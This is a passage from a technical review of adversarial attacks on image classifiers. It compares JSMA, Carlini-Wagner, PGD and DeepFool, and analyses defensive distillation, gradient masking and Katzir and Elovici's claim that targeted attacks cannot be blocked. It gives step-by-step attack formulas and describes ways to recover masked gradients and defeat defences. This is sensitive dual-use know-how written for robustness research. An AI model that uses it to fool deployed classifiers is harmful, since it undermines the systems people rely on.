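3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the model gives the target label or the number of changed pixels has reached its limit. Otherwise return to step 1.

Papernot's group took the slopes from the logits, the layer before softmax. Probabilities always add up to one, so if the group had used them, the other classes' slopes would sum to the negative of the target's slope at every pixel, and the rule would pick the pixel with the steepest slope for the target. Carlini and Wagner point out a drawback of using logits, which is that the rule gives every rival class the same weight. It can therefore reject a pixel that raises the target by 10 because it also raises the least likely class by 15, even though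 that class has no chance of becoming the label.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 MNIST images, aiming for each of the nine other digits in turn and changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. It reached the target in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked 64.7% of the time. The changes were visible, but when they affected less than about 14% of the pixels, volunteers still read 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95% for unaltered images.

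The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. For the pairs of digits that needed large changes, most of the extra change went into leaving the original class. After that, the remaining distance to the target was similar for all pairs. An untargeted attack also has to leave the original class, which suggests that both kinds of attack need much of the same change. The overlap is only partial because a targeted attack moves toward its target, which may not be the shortest way out of the original class.

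JSMA's search over pairs takes a lot of computation on large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while an image for the Inception v3 network has about 36 billion pairs of colour values. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet for this reason. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) later introduced a variant that does not require the attacker to choose a target.

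### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the L-BFGS idea of adding a distance to a loss, but changed the loss. The L2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x') = max(maxₖ≠t zₖ − z_t, −κ).

The inner expression is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is negative once the target's logit is the highest. The constant κ sets how far the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the others, and Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when they measured distances. They wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which keeps it in the valid range of 0 to 1 for any w, and optimised w.

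In this formula c multiplies the loss, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class. Suppose an input has a single feature and there are two classes, where the target trails by 4 logits and gains 2 for each unit of change δ. The attack minimises δ² + c · max(4 − 2δ, 0). When c is below 2, the best δ equals c, which is too small to close the gap. At c = 2, δ reaches 2 and the target draws level. Raising c further does not change δ, because the loss is already zero. With cross-entropy in place of the margin, c = 4 also gives a change of 2, but c = 8 gives 2.42, because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed.

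In a real network, the choice of c matters even with the margin loss. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were larger because the first steps of the search reduced the loss as fast as possible and almost ignored the distance. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared different losses, this took 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, while TGSM needs one. A thousand steps per round usually gave nearly the same result, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing c also saves time. Even the full attack took no more than a few minutes per image.

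Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses on MNIST supports the use of logits. Cross-entropy always reached the target, but its changes were about a quarter larger than those of the margin loss. Three losses based directly on the softmax probabilities often failed, and with the tanh formula they reached the hardest targets in only 17% to 24% of cases. Carlini and Wagner explain that the target's probability has a tiny slope at the original image and a steep one near the target, so no single value of c suits the whole search. They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because the logarithm keeps the slope large for an unlikely class.

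They also built versions for the other two norms. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly and freezes the pixel that contributed least after each run. The L∞ version penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. Changing only the loss makes the attack untargeted. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses a loss that reaches zero once any wrong class leads the true class by κ.

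### Projected gradient descent with a random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) returns to a fixed budget. In its targeted L∞ form, it is iterated TGSM from a random starting point:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random between −ε and ε

The "projection" in the name is the clipping after each step. The random start, which the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) implements in this form, matters when the loss is flat or misleading at the original image. An attacker can also run the method from several starting points and keep any run that reaches the target. Ten runs of 40 steps require 400 gradient computations, far fewer than a full Carlini and Wagner search.

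Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether PGD's starting point makes much difference. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. Their experiments raised the loss of the true class, so they do not show whether the starting point matters as little when the attack aims at a chosen class.

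### Targeted DeepFool

*DeepFool* (2015) was untargeted in its original form. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the nearest boundary with another class, steps to it, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. For a targeted version, *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) simply moves towards the target at every step. If w = ∇z_t − ∇z_y, the step is

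δ = (z_y − z_t) · w / ‖w‖₂².

If the logits were linear, this would be the smallest L2 change that makes the target's logit equal to the true class's. It doesn't account for classes other than these two, so one of them may still have the highest logit, as "dog" did in the truck example.

The methods compare with a sign step as follows:

| Method | What it minimises | Norm | Cost per image and target |
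|---|---|---|---|
| TGSM | target's loss, in one linear step | L∞, fixed budget | one gradient |
| L-BFGS | distance plus target's loss | L2 | one full optimisation per value of c |
| JSMA | number of changed pixels, one pair at a time | L0 | a Jacobian and a search over pairs at every step |
| Carlini and Wagner | distance plus logit margin | L2, L0 or L∞ | up to 200,000 gradients |
| Targeted PGD | target's loss | usually L∞, fixed budget | steps × restarts |
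| Targeted DeepFool | distance to a linearised boundary | L2 | slopes of two logits at every step |

Targeted PGD is the method most clearly still used in testing. AutoAttack includes a refined version of it, along with a targeted version of FAB, an attack that uses linearised boundaries much as DeepFool does. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* was still describing the suite's targeted attacks in 2026. It is harder to establish how often researchers in 2025 and 2026 still run the other methods in their original forms. The Carlini and Wagner attack remains a sensible choice for finding the smallest L2 change. There is less reason to choose L-BFGS or JSMA, because later attacks find smaller changes.

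### How far away the chosen class is

Carlini and Wagner's attack reached every target they tried. The table gives the mean distances it moved the input, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the L0 norm in pixels.

| Norm | Data | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
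| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0 | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The distance to the easiest target stands in for the untargeted distance. A random target required 1.2 to 1.5 times as much change as the easiest one under the L∞ norm, and 1.3 to 3 times as much under L2. The hardest target on ImageNet required 2.5 times as much change as the easiest under L∞, 7 times as much under L2, and changes to more than 100 times as many pixels. Targeting will therefore look much harder in a study that limits the number of changed pixels than in one that limits the change to each pixel.

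The CIFAR-10 averages include the 20% of images that the network already misclassified. If these count as zero distance for the easiest target, the mean L2 distance for the other images is about 0.21 instead of 0.17, and the L2 ratio for a random target falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. For ImageNet, the text says that the easiest and hardest targets come from 100 randomly chosen classes, but the results table labels them "untargeted" and "least likely". If the text is right, the ImageNet ratios are probably too low, because the distances to the easiest and hardest of all the wrong classes would differ more.

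The extra distance gives ordinary networks little protection. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, and even the hardest class was 0.019 away on average. On ImageNet, the hardest class was about 2.5 brightness levels away on average. Carlini and Wagner say they can produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one level. Their averages support this for the easiest targets but not for random or hard ones.

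A single sign step (TGSM) performed much worse. Even when Carlini and Wagner let ε grow as large as necessary, it reached a random target for only 42% of images on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and it almost never reached the hardest target. Iterated TGSM succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three datasets, even for the hardest targets. Adversarial examples for the same targets lay close to the original images, so the low success rates of one-step targeted attacks reflect the limits of a single step.

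### Why these distances are only upper bounds

A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists at the distance it found, but the search may have missed a closer one. In Carlini and Wagner's results for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, their L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.0092, while iterated TGSM needed only 0.0078 on the same network. Similarly, for random MNIST targets, one version of JSMA changed 56 pixels on average, while their L0 attack changed 16.

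Untargeted searches also overestimate distances. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran targeted and untargeted iterated sign attacks on four MNIST networks. On all four, the untargeted attack made a larger average L∞ change than the attack with random targets. On a network with defensive distillation, the averages were 0.283 for the untargeted attack, 0.238 for random targets and 0.165 for the runner-up class. On the same images, the true minimum distance for an untargeted attack can't exceed that for a targeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The untargeted tests used 100 images and the targeted tests used 500, which could explain a small gap but probably not one this large.

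Weng and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on any attack, so they estimated a lower bound. Suppose the true class leads the target by 4 logits, and this lead never falls by more than 20 logits per unit of change anywhere nearby. The attacker then has to change the input by at least 4/20 = 0.2. In general, for target t,

minimum distance ≥ (z_y − z_t) / L,

where L is the steepest slope of the lead in a region around the image, provided the bound does not reach beyond that region. For L2 distances, the slope is the Euclidean length of the gradient. For L∞ distances, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, the same sum that gives the predicted effect of a sign step.

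The CLEVER score estimates L from a sample because checking every point in the region is impossible. It takes 500 batches of 1,024 random points, records the steepest slope in each batch, fits an extreme value distribution to those slopes, and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate. An image's untargeted score is the lowest of its targeted scores over all wrong classes. It therefore can't exceed any targeted score, and only the size of the gap between them is informative.

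The next table compares the average scores with the L2 distances that the Carlini and Wagner attack found on the undefended seven-layer networks in the study.

| Data | Measure | Untargeted | Runner-up | Random target | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLEVER | 0.721 | 0.987 | 1.227 | 1.257 |
| MNIST | attack | 1.500 | 1.504 | 2.005 | 2.377 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLEVER | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
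| CIFAR-10 | attack | 0.195 | 0.188 | 0.372 | 0.836 |

By CLEVER's estimate, a random target is 1.7 times as far away as the nearest wrong class on MNIST and twice as far on CIFAR-10. The attack gives ratios of 1.3 and 1.9. These are close to Carlini and Wagner's figures, so both methods suggest that the extra distance to a random class is moderate on these networks. Their results differ for the least-likely class on CIFAR-10, which is 2.2 times as far away by CLEVER and 4.3 times by the attack. The targeted and untargeted averages again come from different sets of images, which may be why the runner-up on CIFAR-10 appears slightly closer than the nearest wrong class.

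CLEVER does not establish the true minimum either, because it estimates a lower bound and the estimate can be too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows this with a network that first rounds each input to one of 255 steps. The rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER's random samples have slopes of zero and it rates the network as highly robust, although the network is about as easy to fool as before. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can have the same effect without warning.

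Weng's group had already found failures on ordinary networks. For 25% of the images they tested on Inception v3 with the least-likely class as target, the L2 score exceeded the distance at which the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded, so it was not a lower bound. The gaps were mostly small. On two other ImageNet networks, the share of such images was 4%. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later handled input transformations such as rounding by substituting a usable gradient for the missing one. This helps only when the evaluator knows which part of the network blocks the gradient.

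## The argument that targeted attacks cannot be blocked: defensive distillation and the loss gradient

Defensive distillation hides a network's gradient by making the network extremely confident. Researchers found that it stopped the untargeted attack FGSM but not the targeted attack TGSM. Katzir and Elovici used this difference to argue that no defence can stop targeted attacks on a network that is able to learn.

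### How defensive distillation works

Papernot's group, which also devised JSMA, proposed the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It divides every logit in the softmax formula by a number T, called the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.37 at T = 10. The defender then trains two networks of the same design:

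1. Train the first network on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on every training image and record all its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train the second network on the same images at the same temperature, with these probabilities in place of the correct labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

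Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot's group kept both networks the same size because their aim was resistance to attack. They reasoned that the second network learns from the recorded probabilities which classes resemble each other, and that a high temperature makes its output less sensitive to the input. They called the second point an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

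The second network becomes far more confident than an ordinary one. Because the formula divides its logits by 100 during training, the network can fit the training data only by learning logits roughly 100 times larger. Step 4 removes the division, but the large logits remain. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the ten logits for MNIST images and found an average of 5.8 for an undefended network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. With logits that large, softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly one and the other classes almost exactly zero.

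Defensive distillation appeared to work very well in the first tests. Papernot's group ran JSMA, a targeted attack, on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fooled the undefended MNIST network 88.03% of the time and the distilled one less than 1.5% of the time.

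On CIFAR-10, the distilled network's slopes, which these attacks rely on, had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Papernot's group took this as evidence that the distilled network was less sensitive to its input. But a network as easy to fool as the undefended one would have equally tiny slopes if its softmax were saturated, with probabilities so close to zero and one that small changes in the logits hardly moved them.

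### FGSM fails where TGSM succeeds

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested distillation at T = 50 on MNIST and two other datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They tested every model on adversarial examples made for each of the other models as well as on its own, to distinguish a model that resists an attack from one on which the attack merely fails to run.

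On MNIST and notMNIST, but not SVHN, the FGSM examples made for distilled networks were usually identical to the clean images because the gradient had rounded to zero. When Ross and Doshi-Velez tested distilled networks on FGSM examples made for other models, the networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse. Perturbations within the budget could therefore still fool the distilled networks, but FGSM could not find them from those networks' own gradients.

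TGSM's gradients did not vanish when the target was the next label in order, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the others. On MNIST, the distilled networks had the smallest FGSM gradients and the largest TGSM gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that this may be because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and p is tiny for an unlikely class. However, the gradient of p contains a factor of p that cancels the division. A simpler explanation is that TGSM's gradient is a weighted sum of differences between the slopes of the logits, and distillation makes the logits much steeper.

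### When people agree with the attacker

The same study included a third defence, gradient regularisation, which penalises steep input gradients during training. The network minimises

J(x, y) + λ‖∇J(x, y)‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that when they ran JSMA or iterated TGSM on these networks, the altered digits often looked like the target. Accuracy measured against the original labels then stops being meaningful, so they showed 30 altered digits to each of 11 people. Every image had already made its model give the target label. The participants did not know the original digit, and named the two labels that they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give.

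| Images and attack | Participants' judgement | Undefended | Distilled | Gradient-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | target named first | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, JSMA | mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN, iterated TGSM | target named first | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, iterated TGSM | mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit.

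An image is an adversarial example only if people still give it its original label. Nearly half of the SVHN images made for the gradient-regularised network failed this test because people also gave them the target label. Nearly all of the images made for the distilled network passed. The target match rate was 100% for every model in the study, so it did not show this difference.

The study provides better evidence for comparing gradient regularisation with distillation than with no defence. On SVHN, people gave the target label to 40.0% of the images made for the undefended network, only 6.3 percentage points fewer than for the regularised one. The differences between these two models in the share of unreasonable mistakes were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Ross and Doshi-Velez also note that the study's shorter training made the undefended networks more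 robust than usual. Participants saw no unaltered digits, so we don't know how often they would have misread the originals.

### Katzir and Elovici's argument

Katzir and Elovici wanted to explain why TGSM works against distillation. They reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits, trained a small network with and without distillation at T = 30, and plotted the two logits for each test image before and after an attack. The distilled network's logits were about 15 times larger than the undistilled network's. FGSM, its iterated version and JSMA left most images correctly classified, while TGSM, iterated TGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the label. This surprised them because they had assumed that targeted and untargeted attacks are practically equivalent when there are only two classes.

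Their proof concerns the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. The cross-entropy loss for class c can be written as −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The slope of the second term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 when i is c. Hence

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the class whose loss the attacker computes and 0 for the others. As the temperature used in training rises, the network's probability for the true class of a correctly classified image approaches one. For FGSM, the slope at the true class's logit approaches 1 − 1 = 0. For TGSM, the slope at the target's logit approaches 0 − 1 = −1. Back-propagation multiplies these slopes by those of the earlier layers, so if they are all zero at the logits, they are zero at the input as well. Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks and is inherently unsuitable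 against targeted ones.

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's measurements, distilled networks had vanishing FGSM gradients on most images but the largest average gradient of any model, because the gradients on the remaining images were enormous. The formula also explains this pattern. When a distilled network confidently misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability near zero, so the slope FGSM uses is also near −1.

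JSMA seems to contradict this account, since it is a targeted attack and distillation stopped it. Katzir and Elovici describe it as partly untargeted, because it looks for one pixel that lowers the true class's probability and another that raises the target's. Distillation removes the gradient needed to find the first pixel, so the search finds no suitable pair and ends early.

They then argue that the result applies to every defence. The order of the classes in a network's output is arbitrary, and training starts from random weights, so the loss must have a large gradient whenever the network's output disagrees with the label. A targeted attacker computes the loss as if the target were the correct label, which is equivalent to starting to retrain the network with the classes rearranged. A defence that removed the gradient used by the attacker would also remove the one used in training, so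 Katzir and Elovici conclude that a network cannot block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn. The journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), still makes this claim in its abstract.

### Two names for the same step

The two-class experiment is a poor basis for distinguishing targeted from untargeted attacks, because FGSM and TGSM take the same step when there are only two classes. With m = z_y − z_t as the margin, the true class's lead over the only wrong class, the loss gradient is −p_t∇m for FGSM and p_y∇m for TGSM. FGSM goes up its gradient and TGSM goes down its own, so the steps differ only in the positive factors p_t and p_y, which the sign function discards. Distillation can make p_t = 1/(1 + exp(m)) extremely small, but at any finite temperature it stays above zero, so the sign stays the same.

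But a computer stores p_t with limited precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, gives the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose an undefended network has a margin of 8, and distillation multiplies its logits by 15.

| Network | Margin | Size of FGSM's factor, p_t | TGSM's factor, p_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9997 |
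| Distilled | 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³, stored as 0 | 1 |
| Distilled, logits divided by 15 | 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9997 |

The distilled network's FGSM factor is tens of millions of times smaller than the smallest positive number the computer can store, so it underflows and is stored as zero. The slope at the true class's logit, p_y − 1, can become zero at much smaller margins. Once the margin exceeds about 17, p_y is so close to one that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly one.

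Every successful TGSM image in Katzir and Elovici's experiment is therefore the image that FGSM would have produced with more precise arithmetic. Distillation left the attack direction in place and only stopped certain programs from computing it.

The last step of the defence resets the temperature to 1, which doesn't change any label because softmax keeps the logits in the same order at every temperature. A distilled network therefore has the same adversarial examples at T = 30 and T = 1, but its FGSM gradients are much larger at T = 30. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient at whichever temperature is convenient.

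Katzir and Elovici give more evidence that the size of the logits is what matters. They left out the first network and trained a single one on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack matched those of full defensive distillation, so the recorded probabilities, which were supposed to teach the network how the classes resemble each other, had made no measurable difference.

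### How attackers recovered the gradient

Attackers had recovered the gradient three years before Katzir and Elovici's paper. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified JSMA to take gradients from the softmax probabilities after dividing the logits by T, rank pixels by a slightly different rule, and change one pixel at a time. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the original JSMA had succeeded 0.45% of the time. Their version reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an undefended network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

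Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports that L-BFGS also failed on distilled networks because its gradient rounded to zero. It started working again when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T or replaced cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the logits. Their own attacks, which use such a loss, reached every target at T = 100. Distillation did increase the distances somewhat:

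| Data | Target | Mean L2 distance, undefended | Mean L2 distance, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The distance to the easiest target, which stands in for the untargeted distance, grew by about as much as the distance to a random target. If distillation protected against untargeted attacks in particular, the distance to the easiest target should have grown much more. Temperature made no difference either, as the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

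The failures of L-BFGS and JSMA also count against the idea that an attack defeats distillation because it is targeted. Both are targeted, and both failed until someone repaired their arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner learned from Papernot's group that the JSMA tests on distilled networks had used slopes of the softmax probabilities, although the published attack uses the logits. With two classes, the slopes of those probabilities are

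∇p_t = −p_t p_y∇m and ∇p_y = p_t p_y∇m.

The "targeted" and "untargeted" parts of JSMA are equal and opposite, so they vanish together. Katzir and Elovici mention that JSMA is exposed to the masking because it uses the softmax output, and this explains the failure without their division into parts. The slope of a probability behaves differently from that of its logarithm. Two-dimensional examples in Ross's thesis show that probabilities slope most steeply near the boundaries between classes, while the slopes of log probabilities are more even within each region. The version of JSMA that uses the logits fails instead because larger logits magnify the excessive weight its rule gives to very unlikely classes.

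Katzir and Elovici also attribute the Carlini and Wagner attack's success to its being targeted, and state that it has no untargeted version. But it does have one, which differs only in its loss. Like the targeted loss, the untargeted loss uses the logits, so softmax saturation doesn't hide its gradient.

Carlini and Wagner report that the gradient-sign attack, which they write with a target class (making it TGSM), failed on distilled networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez, and later Katzir and Elovici, report that TGSM worked. Differences in software may explain part of the disagreement. A program that computes p_t before taking its logarithm loses the gradient when p_t rounds to zero, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits gets the correct slope of −1. But Carlini and Wagner say that the attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, and that they could not explain why.

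Numerical failures of this kind still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces zero gradients during PGD attacks to 32-bit arithmetic at the softmax layer. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studies the errors in targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed, and identifies underflow and rounding as the main causes. In a targeted attack, TGSM's gradient disappears in the same way once the network confidently gives the target label, because p_t − 1 approaches zero. Yu's remedy is again to rescale the logits, by a factor chosen to keep the error small. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy or the Carlini and Wagner loss.

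### A steep loss does not guarantee a successful attack

Even where the arithmetic works, a slope near −1 at the target's logit doesn't make an attack succeed, since undefended networks have such slopes too. At a margin of 8, an undefended network's p_t − 1 is already −0.9997, so distillation can bring it only 0.0003 closer to −1. Katzir and Elovici write that distillation typically increases the targeted gradient by several orders of magnitude, but this can't happen at the logits of a network that was already confident. The gradient at the input does grow because the logits become steeper, but the margins between them grow too.

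An attack's success depends on the margin and on how fast a change to the image can reduce it, as in the lower bound behind the CLEVER score. If the margin is 8 and falls by at most 20 per unit of L∞ distance, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.4, even though the slope of the loss with respect to the target's logit is −0.9997. Multiplying every logit by 15 raises the margin to 120 and its maximum rate of decrease to 300 per unit, so the lower bound is still 0.4. The loss gradient at the input becomes about 15 times larger, but the network is no easier to fool.

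Sign attacks ignore the gradient's size, so the difference between FGSM's limit of 0 and TGSM's limit of −1 affects them only if a computer rounds FGSM's near-zero value to exactly zero.

### Training uses a different gradient

The wider claim, that blocking targeted attacks would prevent learning, treats the weight gradient that training uses and the input gradient that an attack uses as one. Both pass through the slopes at the logits, but after that they separate. If a logit is the sum of each feature times its weight, then

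slope for a weight = slope at the logit × feature

slope for a feature = slope at the logit × weight.

Logistic regression can begin training with every weight at zero. The input gradient is then zero for every class, so it gives an attacker no direction. The gradient for the weights isn't zero, so the model still learns normally. The weights grow during training, but a classifier needs only enough slope to separate images of different classes, which may be much further apart than the perturbation budget.

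Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with gradient regularisation, choosing penalty strengths that kept at least 97% of the normal accuracy on clean validation images. On MNIST, these networks had much smaller input gradients for the wrong classes than the distilled ones, and they stayed robust to TGSM examples made for other models even when the perturbations were large. Each training step took slightly more than twice as long, and heavier penalties slowed learning and eventually harmed accuracy. These results suggest a gradual trade-off between smooth gradients and easy training rather than a strict choice between them. They don't show that the networks block white-box attacks, however, and Ross and Doshi-Velez say the networks seemed vulnerable to examples made with the networks' own gradients.

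Papernot and McDaniel, who helped invent defensive distillation, also built a network that learned its task and resisted some targeted white-box attacks. Their paper, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), concedes that the original method suffered from gradient masking and numerical instability. The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an eleventh class for suspicious inputs to MNIST's ten digits. The first network processes each training image 20 times, with random parts of the network switched off. The more its logits vary, the more probability the second network learns to give the extra class. The second network classified 97.28% of clean MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

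Papernot and McDaniel attacked the new network with JSMA and a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, each with random targets. These attacks made the undefended network misclassify 92.2% and 96.0% of images, respectively. The new network correctly classified or flagged a large share of the JSMA examples whose L2 change was below 4, but the Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded within a certain range of settings. Examples made for other networks worked about as well as those made for the defended one, which suggests that the defence was not merely hiding its gradient. The test covered only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel call it preliminary. It shows at most that a network can learn and still resist some targeted attacks. Better evidence comes from adversarially trained models that researchers have since tested with much stronger attacks.

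Even a fully trainable network can defeat gradient attacks without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes one with a trainable front end that gradients can pass through. The paper does not claim record robustness and presents the case as a warning that white-box gradient attacks can be of limited use. Trainable networks can therefore block targeted attacks in the sense of making gradient-based attacks fail. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits can't show whether it is possible to ensure that no targeted adversarial example exists within the budget.

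Katzir and Elovici themselves suggest getting around the supposed impossibility by training a network first and then obstructing its ability to learn without harming its accuracy. A deployed classifier usually doesn't need to keep learning. But obstructing learning would be another form of gradient masking, and an attacker could still build adversarial examples on a surrogate model. Katzir and Elovici cite an experiment in which an undefended surrogate and FGSM, an untargeted attack, were enough to make a distilled network misclassify most of the altered images.

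Proving that adversarial examples are unavoidable requires a different kind of argument. Researchers at the University of Maryland describe a broad class of problems in which no classifier can avoid them. The limits they describe depend on the data's distribution and number of dimensions, rather than on the loss gradient an attacker uses.

### The strongest form of the claim

A narrower version of Katzir and Elovici's argument is sound. A defence can flatten the loss for the true class by making the network more confident, but that confidence also keeps the slope of each wrong class's loss, with respect to that class's logit, close to −1. This follows from softmax and cross-entropy alone, so it holds for any network design and any number of classes. On ImageNet, an attacker who finds the true class's loss flat has 999 other losses to try. A defence that depends on a saturated softmax therefore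 cannot stop an attacker who accurately computes the loss for a wrong class.

To stop that attacker too, the defender has to change the slopes of the logits themselves. One option is to make the slopes small compared with the margins, which makes the network harder to fool by any method. The other is to interrupt back-propagation. Training also needs back-propagation, so the defender has to interrupt it after training or train with a substitute gradient. Katzir and Elovici's claim about learning is closest to true in this last case.

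Their result also gives evaluators a quick test for vanished gradients. If TGSM changes many more labels than FGSM on the same images with the same perturbation limit, FGSM has missed some of the network's errors, and a vanished gradient is a likely reason. The evaluator can then divide the logits by a constant and run FGSM again. If its success rate rises sharply, the network's apparent resistance came from the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic.

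## Tests with full access to adversarially trained models

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give attacked images their original labels, is one of the few defences that have remained effective against white-box attackers. This makes it the fairest setting for comparing targeted and untargeted attacks. Researchers making this comparison have reached opposite conclusions, partly because some targeted one wrong class per image and others targeted every wrong class.

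### The first ImageNet experiment

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial examples, made with a single TGSM step towards the least-likely class. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 brightness levels for each image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The training reduced accuracy on clean images from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table shows how often the network still gave the correct label under attack.

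| Attack | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely class | undefended | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least-likely class | adversarially trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least-likely class | undefended | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated, least-likely class | adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
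| Iterated, untargeted | undefended | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated, untargeted | adversarially trained | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training on one-step examples made the one-step attack almost ineffective but gave almost no protection against iterated attacks. Kurakin's group also tried training on iterated examples, which took far more computation and brought no benefit.

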